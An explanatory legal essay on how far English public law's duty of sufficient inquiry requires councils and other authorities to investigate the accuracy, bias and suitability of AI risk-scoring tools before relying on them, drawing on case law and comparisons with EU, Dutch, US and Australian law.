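# What a deployer must find out before relying on AI outputs

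## Deployers, developers and the decisions that rest on AI outputs

Public authorities increasingly use AI systems built by other organisations to help make decisions about people. Under the duty of sufficient inquiry, English public law requires an authority to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides. When an AI output feeds into the decision, the authority may have to inform itself about the system as well as the person concerned. How much it must find out, and how much it may take on trust from the supplier, is still largely unsettled.

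Since November 2017, Cherwell District Council in Oxfordshire has run new claims for Housing Benefit (help with rent) and Council Tax Reduction through risk-scoring software. The software uses the claimant's household, income and capital to score each claim as low, medium or high, and claimants with higher scores must produce more evidence. The council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025), a report to the councillors who review the scheme each year, has one sentence on how well the model works. It states that the model is based on councils' past data and has undergone validation at several of them. In March 2026 councillors renewed the policy for another year, according to the council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2026).

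Suppose an official at Cherwell council opens a claim marked high, asks for the extra documents, finds them unconvincing and signs a refusal. By then, the council should have known what the tool's score predicts, which could be fraud, honest mistakes, or only resemblance to claims that somebody investigated in the past. It might also have asked how many honest claimants end up in the high band, whether they tend to be of a particular age or background, and whether any of the authorities in the validation exercise resembled Cherwell.

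Reading Borough Council's minutes, *Housing Benefit & Council Tax Support Scheme*, record that councillors reviewing a similar policy for 2025/26 asked officers whether fraud was proportionally more common in the high-risk group than in the low-risk group. The manager responsible said she would need to look at the data. The council had used risk scoring since June 2010, and at the same meeting the committee noted that the policy had been effective since it began. The council was continuing to use the tool, and calling it effective, without the most basic fact about its performance to hand, though this does not show that the tool performed badly.

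### Who builds the system and who uses it

The EU AI Act's definitions, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, are a convenient starting point, although the Act does not govern English councils. A deployer is a body "using an AI system under its authority". This excludes people who use one privately. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. "Developer" is a plainer word for an organisation that builds and supplies a system.

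The distinction between developer and deployer is not always clear. A council that commissions a bespoke tool and runs it under its own name might be both provider and deployer, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls for careful analysis of how much control over outsourced development makes the customer a provider. The developer is not always a company. In *A5/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it would send each of them a monthly risk score for every live Housing Benefit claim in its area, so the developer is a ministry and the deployers are local authorities. In other cases, one company can train a general-purpose model, a second can build a product on it, and the council can buy the product. The council may then have no contract with the company that trained the model.

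Developers and deployers know different things. The developer knows the model's design, the training data it learned from, and the testing data used to check its performance independently before release. It may also have heard about faults from other customers. A deployer sees this information only if the developer shares it voluntarily or is required to by contract. The deployer knows the setting: the question to be decided under the statute, the people who apply, how officers treat a score when they are busy, and what later happened to the claims. A developer could truthfully report that its model did well on data from five city boroughs without knowing how it would do in a rural district.

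The imbalance matters more for machine learning than for rules-based systems. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, distinguishes rules-based systems, in which programmers write every "if this, then that", from machine learning, in which an algorithm builds a mathematical model from data. An official can in principle read the rules and check whether they fit the law. A learned model is much harder to read, so a deployer depends more on tests of how it behaves.

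Suppliers may also keep secret how their tools work. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* comes from Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes these tools, and its language is heated, but it draws on documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests. It reports that at one time a third of councils scored benefit claims in this way, using software from firms including the credit reference agency TransUnion and the data company Xantura. Xantura's model used factors including age, gender, number of children and a profile of the claimant's postcode. Xantura set the weight of each factor and kept it secret. Council officers could raise a score in some circumstances but could not lower one that looked wrong.

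### Automated and assisted decisions

UK data protection law classifies decisions by how much a human is involved. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Articles 22A to 22C of the UK GDPR, the main data protection statute, require special safeguards for these decisions when they have serious effects. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes with the help of an AI score, summary or recommendation.

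Whether a decision is solely automated therefore depends on whether a person is meaningfully involved. Draft guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator, explains what this requires in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should look at the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority and discretion to change it, and consider the data and factors behind it. Checking a sample of cases is not enough, because nobody looks at the rest. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either. If a system uses profiling to decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit and how much they get, the decision is solely automated unless someone meaningfully reviews the result. By contrast, a personnel manager who reads clocking-in data and then decides to warn a late employee has made the decision personally.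 The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* also rules out the "rubber stamp".

Whether the use of a risk score counts as automated decision-making depends on what happens after the score is produced. The ICO's *What is ADM?* gives the example of an insurance premium. Producing the score is profiling, and setting the premium from it without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making. In Cherwell's process, an official decides the claim, but the score largely determines how much evidence the claimant must provide. It is debatable whether a demand for more evidence is serious enough for the legal safeguards to apply.

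According to the ICO's list, the reviewer should have the training to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". An official cannot learn a tool's limitations from an employer that never discovered them. On that reading, a council that asks its supplier nothing may find that its human reviewer does not count, and that a decision it considered assisted was solely automated. The guidance is not yet final, though. The ICO still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November.

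The authority is responsible for the decision in either case. For solely automated decisions, the statute requires the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use the personal data, to provide safeguards. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is addressed to organisations that deploy a vendor's product as well as to those that build their own. For assisted decisions, the special safeguards do not apply even where the AI materially influenced the result, as Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), but the public authority remains legally responsible. A contract may let the council recover money from its supplier, but a refused claimant still challenges the council's decision, and challenges an assisted decision mainly under the ordinary rules of public law.

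### What a court examines

The usual way to enforce those rules is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* describes it as a challenge to how a body reached its decision, "rather than the rights and wrongs of the conclusion reached". Someone who only thinks the official got the answer wrong may do better to appeal, where an appeal exists.

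The Institute for Government's *Judicial review* lists three main grounds: illegality (the body had no power to do what it did), procedural unfairness (it was biased, say, or refused to hear the person) and irrationality (no reasonable person could have decided that way). Breach of human rights is a further ground. If a claim succeeds, the court may quash the decision (which strips it of legal effect), declare it unlawful, or order the body to take or stop an action. The court does not replace the official's decision with its own, and the body may lawfully reach the same decision again.

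The refused claimant in Cherwell would therefore have to show a flaw in how the council made its decision, not just that the score was wrong. One such flaw would be relying on the score without learning something the council plainly needed to know. Courts judge the adequacy of an authority's inquiries by the standard of irrationality, which the Institute for Government calls "a very high bar". Even if the claimant won, the council might reconsider the case with better information and refuse it again.

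Only 184 of the 3,597 claims for judicial review in 2018 reached a full hearing, according to the Institute for Government. The public body won half of those and lost 40%. The figures are old and cover every kind of decision, but they help to explain why case law on AI tools has built up slowly. Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* counted 55 algorithmic tools in administrative use on the charity's register as of 2025, and warned that a lack of judicial scrutiny could let unlawful practice develop. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, took up automated decisions by public bodies in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). One of its reasons, given in SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, is that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising such decisions, because public law developed to hold human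 officials to account.

### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of how well a system does its job. A council might run the tool on a thousand old claims whose outcomes it already knows and count the correct scores. A false positive is a false alarm, such as an honest claim that the tool rates high risk, and a false negative is a missed case, such as a fraudulent claim that it rates low risk. A bias test measures whether errors or outcomes differ between groups, such as whether the tool rates honest claimants under 25 as high risk more often than honest claimants over 45. Monitoring is measurement that continues once the system is in use, such as a monthly count of the fraud found in each risk band.

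"Accuracy" can mean several different things. Williams imagines a system that must pick out pictures of suns from a mixture of 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It labels seven pictures as suns and is right about four of them. Five reasonable measures of its performance each produce a different result.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Suns that the system found, out of all the suns | 4 of 14 (29%) |
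| Specificity | Bolts that it rejected, out of all the bolts | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Precision | Correct answers among its "sun" labels | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Negative predictive value | Correct answers among its rejections | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Accuracy | Correct answers among all the pictures | 10 of 23 (43%) |

Which measure matters depends on which mistake does more harm. Williams observes that if the suns were tumours, missing them might be worse than raising false alarms, and sensitivity might matter more than overall accuracy.

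A tool's flags are also much less reliable when the thing it is meant to detect is rare. If 20 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a tool correctly classifies 90% of the fraudulent claims and 90% of the honest ones, it flags 18 fraudulent claims and 98 honest ones. About five in six flagged claims are therefore honest. A supplier could still advertise the tool as 90% accurate, although a tool that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate. An official who knows only the accuracy figure cannot tell how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent.

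Something similar may have happened with the DWP's monthly scores. The department told councils that a pilot had shown its model to be "a good predictor" of a change in a claimant's circumstances. According to Big Brother Watch, 68% of the high-risk claims in the pilot involved an overpayment, but in real use only 34% of full reviews led to any change in payment. The second figure includes underpayments as well as overpayments, which makes the drop harder to excuse. Over three years councils reviewed almost 380,000 people who were getting the right amount, about 200,000 more than the pilot had implied. Part of the cause may be that the department singles out the 400,000 highest scores, a fixed quota that includes weaker cases when there are too few strong ones. Councils were well placed to notice the drop because they carried out the reviews.

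Monitoring results can be misleading. Cherwell committed to tracking each month the share of claims in every risk band and the fraud and error found in each, which is more information than Reading's manager had. But claimants in the low band face lighter checks, so the council will find less fraud among them even if just as much exists. Full checks on a random sample of low-risk claims would avoid this problem. Bias is also easy to misjudge. Cherwell's officers told councillors that age was the only legally protected characteristic in the model and that equality law allowed its use to prevent fraud. Even if both points are right, the tool may still make more mistakes about some groups than others, because an input such as postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

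Under public-law doctrine, how many of these measurements a deployer must have before it relies on a tool depends on what a reasonable authority would need to know for the particular decision. The companies that build the most capable AI models also have voluntary standards, which set out the tests and safeguards they require of themselves before release. Systems also come with documentation, such as a model card, which is a short statement by the developer of what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what its limits are.

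## The public-law duty to make sufficient inquiry

The English duty to find things out before deciding comes from a dispute over grammar schools, which select their pupils by ability. In November 1975 the education minister approved a plan by Tameside council, near Manchester, to end selection at its five grammar schools from the following September. The approval allowed the plan but did not require the council to carry it out. In May 1976 the opposition won control of the council after campaigning to keep the grammar schools, and the new council proposed to leave all five as they were. Most of the roughly 3,000 children about to start secondary school would keep the places they already had, but 783 children applied for 240 places at two of the grammar schools.

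The council had less than three months to fill those places and planned to use interviews and the primary schools' reports and records. Several teachers' unions opposed the plan, and only three of the 49 primary head teachers agreed to hand over their reports. On 11 June the minister ordered the council to go back to the old scheme. Section 68 of the Education Act 1944 let him do this if he was "satisfied" that the council was proposing to act unreasonably. Within seven weeks the dispute reached the House of Lords, then the highest court. Lord Wilberforce (1976) and the four judges sitting with him ruled against the minister in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC*.

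The central issue was the meaning of "unreasonably". The minister could not use section 68 merely because he disagreed with the council or thought its selection process would be rushed. He had to be satisfied that no sensible council would have attempted it. According to Lord Diplock, that depended partly on whether the head teachers would keep refusing to help once the minister had declined to stop the council. There was no sign in the minister's letter or his officials' sworn statements that he had considered this.

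Other evidence suggested that the selection was feasible. Twenty teachers had volunteered for a selection panel, and in the London borough of Barnet, eight panels of three teachers had regularly chosen 850 pupils from about 3,000 in ten working days. A former education officer from Gloucestershire, however, thought the job would take a twelve-week term. But if experts disagreed about whether the plan could work, it was hard to say that no sensible council would try it. The minister's other reasons, about staffing and building work, had failed by the time the case reached the Lords, and Lord Diplock thought the minister had probably not had the facts.

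Lord Diplock put the test as two questions. Did the minister ask himself the right question, and did he "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" so that he could answer it correctly? The order matters because an authority that misreads its statute will collect facts about the wrong thing. Lord Diplock decided the case on the first question, finding that the minister had never considered the right issue. Huq reads the speech as faulting the minister on the second as well, because he knew of the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage without them. The speech supports this second criticism less clearly than the first. Later courts nevertheless developed the second question into the duty of sufficient inquiry, also called the *Tameside* duty.

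### How much inquiry is enough

In later cases, the courts made this a modest duty. The leading case is *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014). Richard III's bones had been found in Leicester, and a group representing his distant relatives wanted the justice minister to reconsider the licence for reburying him in Leicester Cathedral and to consult widely first. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Richard III* (2014), the High Court held that the minister already knew enough. He knew the rival claims of Leicester and York, and he knew that there were no close relatives to ask. The campaign's leader was a sixteenth-generation great-nephew, and the king's living relatives might number in the millions, so the minister would have learned nothing significant by asking them.

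At paragraphs 99 and 100 the court summarised the law in six principles, which the Court of Appeal repeated at paragraph 70 of *Balajigari & Ors v SSHD* (2019). An authority need only take reasonable steps to inform itself. The authority, not the court, decides which inquiries to make and how far to take them, provided its choice is rational. A judge who thinks further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable cannot intervene for that reason alone. The judge must ask whether any reasonable authority could have thought the material it had was sufficient. The duty may in practice require an authority to consult outside bodies with special knowledge, but its purpose is to secure a rational decision, not fairness to the person affected. Finally, the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have all the relevant material.

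Paragraph 139 of *Plantagenet Alliance* adds that a challenge based on missing information succeeds only if the information is so important or central that the decision is irrational without it. A claimant who lists ten things the authority might usefully have looked up will therefore lose unless the decision is irrational without at least one of them.

The principle about wide discretion is the only one of the six that favours more inquiry. If a statute grants a permit to anyone who meets four conditions, an official needs the facts about those conditions. A statute that lets the official refuse whenever refusal seems "expedient" gives wider discretion, so many more facts could matter, and it does little to narrow them down.

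In *Balajigari* itself the principle did not help the claimants. The Home Office had refused migrants permanent residence because the earnings they had declared to it did not match their tax returns, which it took as a sign of dishonesty. The migrants argued that it should have asked the tax authority, HMRC, whether it had treated the errors as careless or deliberate. The Court of Appeal held that the Home Office could ask but did not have to. HMRC might have decided not to investigate a return simply to save money, so the lack of an investigation proved little. An applicant could also tell the Home Office if HMRC had imposed a lower penalty or none.

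The migrants had more success on procedural fairness. The court held that the Home Office should have told applicants what it suspected and let them respond before refusing their applications. The judges saw no need for a separate duty to ask HMRC if applicants had that opportunity. This reasoning depends on the applicant knowing the missing fact. It would be much weaker if only the authority, or one of its contractors, could find out.

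### What a claimant must show

The rationality standard behind these principles is also called the *Wednesbury* standard, after a 1947 case. In *The Law Society v. The Lord Chancellor*, the judges Leggatt and Carr (2018) divided it into two parts. Under the first, a decision may be unlawful because its result falls outside the range that a reasonable authority could reach. Under the second, it may be unlawful because of flawed reasoning, such as when the authority relied heavily on something irrelevant, had no evidence for an important step, or made a serious logical or methodological error. Failures of inquiry usually fall under the second part, so a claimant can win even if a better-informed authority might properly have reached the same result.

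The claimant has to start from what the authority knew at the time. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) explains that information that comes to light later does not count unless the authority should have had it already. The claimant must then identify the gap and show that no reasonable authority would have gone ahead without filling it. Even then, a statute has since 2015 required the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would have been much the same without the error.

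Claimants do sometimes win. Tomlinson and colleagues list several recent examples, including two against local councils. In 2021 a court ruled against Birmingham City Council for going ahead with the compulsory purchase of a property without inspecting the inside or asking for documents to show whether anyone was living there. In 2022 Lambeth council lost because it had placed a family in temporary housing outside the borough with no evidence that it had looked into how changing schools would affect the children. In both cases the missing facts were easy to obtain and central to the decision. The Lambeth judge was also willing to infer from the lack of records that the council had made no inquiries, so an authority that asked the right questions but wrote nothing down could lose too.

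Tomlinson and colleagues point out that courts also vary how strictly they apply the irrationality standard according to context, and look harder at some decisions of great public importance. This makes the duty flexible, but also makes it hard for an authority to know in advance how much inquiry a court will expect.

### Flawed figures and missing data

The 2018 *Law Society* case shows how the courts deal with a decision based on a statistic. The government pays solicitors for Crown Court legal aid work by a formula that includes the number of pages of prosecution evidence. In 2017 the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, lowered the cap on counted pages from 10,000 to 6,000. He said a 2014 ruling, *Napper*, had pushed up the bill by leading officials to count more electronic material, such as phone records. The Legal Aid Agency put the increase due to *Napper* at £33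 million a year. The new cap would save between £26 million and £36 million, which appeared to match.

To get its estimate, the agency sorted cases by offence and by how they ended. It then compared spending in one year with spending in the next, adjusting for the number of cases, which gave the rise in the average cost per case. The agency assumed that the whole rise came from extra pages, and that all the extra pages came from *Napper*.

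The Law Society, which represents solicitors, hired an econometrician, Abigail Adams, who found two serious flaws. The agency had ignored the length of trials and the number of defendants, although both strongly affect cost. Cases with trials of at least 40 days cost £50,164 on average, compared with £1,502 for shorter ones, and the number of long trials for serious drug offences and large frauds had almost doubled in three years. The agency had also ignored the fact that costs were already rising. The average cost of a trial had risen by 16% in the year before the one in which *Napper* was decided.

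Officials had also compared the wrong pair of years, and when they redid the calculation with later data they got £31 million, close to the original £33 million. *Napper* dated from November 2014 and can have had only a limited effect on the first period studied, so the similar rise in both periods suggested that costs had been climbing anyway. Leggatt and Carr concluded that no reasonable decision-maker could have relied on the £33 million figure. They also found the public consultation unfair, because the ministry had kept the analysis from the people it consulted, and they quashed the regulations.

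However, the judges were cautious about reviewing technical work. A technical error need not be obvious to a layperson, but it must be "incontrovertible" once an expert has explained it. If another qualified expert rationally disagrees, the irrationality claim fails. The Law Society succeeded because the government's own experts did not defend the agency's method. If one of them had rationally defended it, the figure would probably have survived, because the court would not have chosen between the experts.

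During the litigation, the government also tried to defend its decision with a more sophisticated analysis by a ministry statistician, which put the effect of *Napper* at £27.8 million or £32.5 million, depending on the technique. Adams found no statistically significant effect. Leggatt and Carr declined to resolve the disagreement. The government had based its decision on the earlier analysis, and a better one done afterwards could not make that decision lawful, so an authority has to do its checking before it decides.

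This case was strictly about flawed reasoning rather than insufficient inquiry. The two are closely related, since a competent check of the analysis would have exposed the flaws, but incomplete information does not always make the reasoning flawed. The ministry had no data on how much of the page count was electronic, a seemingly large gap in a policy aimed at electronic evidence. The judges accepted this gap because other figures gave some support to the belief that *Napper* had raised costs, but they rejected the £33 million figure because the size of the cut depended on it.

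The High Court made a similar distinction when the Law Society challenged a later decision on criminal legal aid fees. According to the press summary of *Law Society v Lord Chancellor* (2024), the Lord Chancellor could lawfully decide without more data or monitoring, particularly given the urgency, but he should have modelled the economic effects of raising fees by 11% instead of 15%. Without that modelling, he could not tell whether the lower figure would keep the criminal legal aid system sustainable, which was the purpose of the exercise.

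A Court of Appeal ruling of March 2026 was more favourable to the public body. Kirklees Council had decided to sell its dementia care homes based on a report that used cost figures from 2023/24, and the High Court judge thought it unreasonable to use figures that old. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to 11KBW's *Hughes v Kirklees Council 2026 EWCA Civ 308*, a note from the chambers of the council's barrister, it held that a court should not fault an officer's report to councillors unless the report is "significantly misleading". The claimant also complained that the council had never modelled the savings from running the homes more efficiently. According to Solicitors Journal's *Hughes v Kirklees Council*, the court dismissed this as a restated *Tameside* argument, which the claimant had already conceded in the High Court. The ruling therefore leaves the duty unchanged but gives officers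 some latitude in how they present figures to the councillors who decide.

A different problem arises when an authority has no figures because it never collected any, for example when a council has never counted how often its risk scores were wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues argue that the duty of inquiry covers such failures, even when they concern a whole system rather than one person's case. Their clearest example is a 2021 claim by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, which said that the Home Office had set a cut-off date for certain immigration applications without gathering enough data about its effects. Both the judge and the Home Office accepted that there was a duty of inquiry and that rationality was the test. But the judge called the test "necessarily high" and refused permission for the claim to go ahead. The case is good evidence that such a claim can be brought, but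 it gives little reason to expect one to succeed. Tomlinson and colleagues concede that system-wide claims may be harder to win, although they add that digital records have made data much cheaper to collect. If so, authorities should find it harder over time to justify not having collected it.

### Similar duties in other legal systems

European Union law imposes a duty of careful and impartial examination, which the Court of Justice set out in *Technische Universität München* (1991). A Munich university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted the exemption from customs duty for scientific instruments. The European Commission refused because a group of experts had advised that a European manufacturer made an equivalent. The Commission told the court that it always followed the group's advice, as it had no other source of information. The court found nothing to show that the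 experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or had consulted anyone who did, and it held the decision invalid. It reasoned that because the Commission needed room for judgment on technical matters, the Commission had to respect procedural guarantees, including the duty to examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case".

The Netherlands sets out these duties in a statute, the General Administrative Law Act. Under article 3:2, an authority preparing a decision must gather the necessary knowledge about the relevant facts and the interests at stake. Under article 3:9, if a decision rests on an adviser's investigation, the authority must satisfy itself that the adviser carried it out with care. Article 3:9 covers only advisers with a statutory role, but Dutch courts have drawn a similar duty from article 3:2 for other outside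 experts. The authority must check that the adviser worked carefully, that the reasoning is intelligible and that the conclusions follow from it, but it does not have to repeat the investigation. If there are concrete reasons for doubt, it must look further.

In the United States, courts can set aside a federal agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious". In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the road safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. This agency had not even considered requiring airbags alone. Lower courts have applied the same approach to computer models. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the environmental agency's classification of an industrial chemical as high-risk.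 The agency had used a general model of how pollutants spread through the air, without adequately explaining why it suited a chemical that does not behave like a gas at ordinary temperatures. American judges accept simplified models and usually defer to agencies on technical choices, but the model must bear a rational relationship to what it represents, and the agency must be able to defend its assumptions if challenged.

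Australian law imposes the weakest duty to inquire. In *SZIAI* (2009), a man from Bangladesh sought asylum as a member of the Ahmadi religious minority and produced certificates to prove his membership. The tribunal made inquiries through an Ahmadi association, which reported that the certificates were forgeries. He argued that the tribunal should then have contacted the people who had supposedly signed them. The High Court of Australia held that the tribunal had a duty to review the decision before it but no general duty to inquire. The court left open the possibility that failing to make an obvious inquiry about a critical, easily checked fact might sometimes make a decision unlawful. It found no such failure here because nothing suggested that a further inquiry would have produced anything useful.

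Under all of these systems, an authority need not know everything, and the facts on which its decision depends matter most. The systems differ mainly in what the authority must justify. An Australian claimant must point to an inquiry that was obvious, critical and easy. An English claimant can complain that the authority skipped a more laborious one, such as the modelling in the 2024 legal aid case, but must show that no reasonable authority would have done without it. American law puts more weight on explanation, so an agency that cannot say why its model fits the problem is open to challenge even if the model is good. EU and Dutch law are stricter in form, since the court asks directly whether the authority took care. The difference may be smaller in practice, because English judges adjust the rationality standard to the context.

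Dutch and English law differ most on this duty when an authority relies on someone else's work. A Dutch authority that simply accepts an outside expert's findings breaches its own duty to check how the expert reached them. In England, the person affected would have to persuade the court that no reasonable authority could have skipped that check.

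## Whether the duty reaches the AI tool itself

The cases that shaped the duty of sufficient inquiry concerned missing facts about the people and places affected, such as whether anyone lived in a house or how a change of school would affect a child. A decision based on an AI tool's output also depends on facts about the tool, such as how often its high scores are wrong. Huq argues in a December 2026 blog post that the duty covers these facts as well. In the closest English ruling, *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal faulted a police force for not checking facial recognition software for bias, but it based that finding on the public sector equality duty.

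### From the applicant to the tool

Huq starts from settled law, under which the information an authority needs depends on the power it is using. Suppose an official refuses an application mainly because software rated it as weak. Whether the rating is a good reason for refusal depends on how the software produces its ratings and how often they are wrong, so an official who knows neither has no basis for giving the rating any weight. Huq concludes that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability. Suitability is whether the tool addresses the question in the statute, using inputs that the law treats as relevant. Reliability is how often the tool is wrong, in what ways and for whom.

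According to Huq, how much an authority must investigate a tool depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool. Software that sorts applications by date needs almost no investigation, but a tool whose recommendations officers nearly always follow needs a good deal. An authority therefore has to find out how its staff use a tool before it can judge how much else to find out. The contract may describe the tool as advisory even though officers hardly ever depart from its recommendations.

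Public law already has a rule against officials handing over their decisions. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, traces how judges developed this rule in response to the expanding government of the 1940s, and how it came to permit a great deal of delegation. Butler concludes that the rule has serious difficulty accommodating algorithms, so Huq's argument may still be needed. For AI-assisted decisions, which Butler calls "augmented", the duty of inquiry has a practical advantage over the delegation rule because a court can accept that the official made the decision and ask only what the authority knew about the software.

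Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, had suggested something similar a year earlier in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers. He said courts could perhaps use a *Tameside*-style duty to make an authority reasonably examine the risk of bias in the system it chooses. He also thought courts should check whether the human decision-maker had considered the system's accuracy in live use and the relevant factors it leaves out. The lecture does not bind courts, and Sales put the idea tentatively, but he evidently considers it arguable.

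### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Huq uses homelessness as an example. English councils must secure housing for eligible homeless people who have a "priority need" and did not become homeless intentionally. Under section 189(1)(c) of the Housing Act 1996, people have a priority need if they are vulnerable because of old age, mental illness, disability or some "other special reason". For a single adult, a finding of vulnerability can determine whether the council has to house them or only help them look for somewhere to live.

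Suppose a supplier trains a tool on thousands of old applications, each labelled with the officer's finding. For each new applicant, the tool estimates the probability that an officer would find that person vulnerable. The supplier tests the tool on applications kept out of the training data, and it matches the officers' findings 95% of the time. The council could reasonably regard the tool as reliable.

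The legal question is instead whether the applicant is significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person who happened to need accommodation, as the UK Supreme Court held in *Hotak and others v London Borough of Southwark and another* (2015). The officer has to assess how the particular applicant would cope if homeless. Help from relatives counts only if the council is satisfied that it will be consistent and predictable. Under a later Court of Appeal ruling, quoted by the county court judge Monty (2026) in *Clarke v RB Greenwich*, the test is whether the applicant risks harm that an ordinary person would not, and whether that harm would make a noticeable difference to their ability to deal with being homeless.

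Old files may reflect a different test. Before *Hotak*, councils compared applicants with an ordinary homeless person, using a formula from a 1998 judgment. *Changing the meaning of 'vulnerable' under the homelessness legislation* (Loveland, 2017) describes the formula as a mantra in councils' decision letters. Successive editions of the government's guidance printed it in bold. *The Supreme Court on vulnerability* (Hutchings) points out that the formula was 16 years old when the Supreme Court rejected it. Comparing applicants with people who are already homeless can make the test too hard to meet, because many homeless people are in poor health. A tool that learned from those files would reproduce the old comparison, however accurately it predicted the findings.

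The supplier could leave out everything decided before May 2015, but newer files still record officers' conclusions, which can be wrong. Loveland cites research showing that officers' views of what their council can afford strongly influence their decisions, and doubts that *Hotak* would change those decisions as much as it changed the law. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants meet the legal test but officers accept only 300 of them and refuse everyone else. A tool that reproduces every finding will be 100% accurate in the supplier's test, and will turn away a quarter of the people who qualify. The test cannot reveal this because it treats the officers' findings as correct.

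The courts treat vulnerability as a matter of judgment for the officer, so there is no separate list of right answers. But a council could ask experienced reviewers to decide a sample of old applications again under the current test, without seeing the original results. It could also look at cases where the decision changed on internal review. Either check would provide evidence about the tool's suitability that measuring its agreement with past officers cannot.

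These tools also learn from correlations, and Williams lists the use of correlation instead of causation among the challenges that algorithms pose for administrative law. *Clarke* involved no AI, but it shows how the problem could arise. The applicant had told Greenwich council that he had suicidal thoughts every day. The council commissioned a medical report from an outside firm, whose doctor noted a low dose of antidepressants and no history of hospital admission, and advised that he was not significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person. A model could easily pick up on hospital admissions because they are recorded. If officers had mostly refused people without admissions, the lack of one would predict refusal well. But some people have no admissions because they never sought help, and their health could still collapse on the street.

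Hospital admission can still be relevant. A doctor may sensibly treat it as one sign among several, and an officer who reads the doctor's report can see how much it mattered. An officer given a score instead may not know that a missing hospital record produced most of it. Sales would have courts ask whether the decision-maker considered if each input had an explainable and justifiable link to the decision's purpose, and how uncertain any causal connection was.

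Comparing applicants with one another can also mislead, because a seriously ill person can look average in a group with a great deal of mental illness. In *Ajilore v London Borough of Hackney*, Lord Justice Underhill (2014) reasoned that a high suicide rate among homeless people might show only that people already at risk tend to lose their homes, which would make them no less vulnerable. He said the question of who counts as an ordinary homeless person "cannot be answered purely statistically". He was applying the old comparison, but his reasoning also applies to a tool that ranks applicants.

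A flawed tool would not make every decision unlawful. Two of the appeals the Supreme Court decided together in *Hotak* ended differently. Mr Kanu, who had physical illnesses, psychotic symptoms and suicidal thoughts, won because Southwark had used the wrong comparison. Mr Johnson's council got both the comparison and the statistics wrong, but he lost because, according to 42BR's *Housing Law Bulletin No 5*, the actual basis of its decision was not wrong. An officer who weighed the medical evidence properly and would have refused whatever the tool's score is in the same position as Mr Johnson's council. If the refusal depended on the score, the case looks more like Mr Kanu's.

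### Whether the rationality standard is strong enough

The most obvious objection to Huq is that the rationality standard leaves authorities much latitude. Paul Craig, in the tenth edition of *Administrative Law* (2025), questions whether it is sufficient for AI. Huq reports Craig's view that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Alternatively, Craig suggests, courts could look harder at decisions where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard can already do this, because what an authority needs to know to decide rationally varies with the circumstances. Heavier reliance on a tool therefore calls for more inquiry, even though the court applies the same threshold.

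Homelessness law gives Huq some support. Monty cites a 2006 ruling in which the Court of Appeal agreed that the inquiries a council needs to make depend on what is at stake. The court said that a great deal is at stake when there is a significant risk of suicide. If serious consequences can require a council to make more inquiries about a person, they can presumably also require it to make more inquiries about software that affects the same decision.

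Under either Craig's approach or Huq's, a council that knew nothing about how well its tool worked would be in trouble, and one that had tested it thoroughly would be fairly safe. The choice between them matters more for a council that obtained the supplier's 95% figure, took a reference from another council and stopped there, without learning that the figure measured agreement with past officers or how the tool performed for people with mental illness. Under the rationality standard, the council could argue that a reasonable authority might have been content with that. The 2018 legal aid judgment suggests that a rational expert willing to defend the supplier's test could save the council's case. A court using Craig's more searching review could decide for itself that the council should have asked what the 95% meant.

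Craig's approach would therefore catch thin inquiries that Huq's might let through. Huq's answer also depends on judges being willing to adjust the standard. The 2021 immigration case, which failed because the test was "necessarily high", gives little reason to expect that. Loveland likewise found courts unwilling to scrutinise councils' homelessness decisions rigorously. But closer review would require judges to say how much testing is enough. Sales, discussing challenges to whole systems, repeats the Supreme Court's warning that courts are poorly equipped for statistical exercises.

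Part of Craig's concern may be about evidence. A refused applicant seldom knows how a tool works, and must normally bring a claim within three months. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, Sales would consider making the authority explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the one case, because the authority holds that information. He would also prefer the authority's duty to disclose relevant facts candidly to begin before the claim does. These changes would not alter the rationality threshold, but a council with only a supplier's headline figure would have to explain to the court why it had trusted that figure.

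### A file, a trigger and an audit

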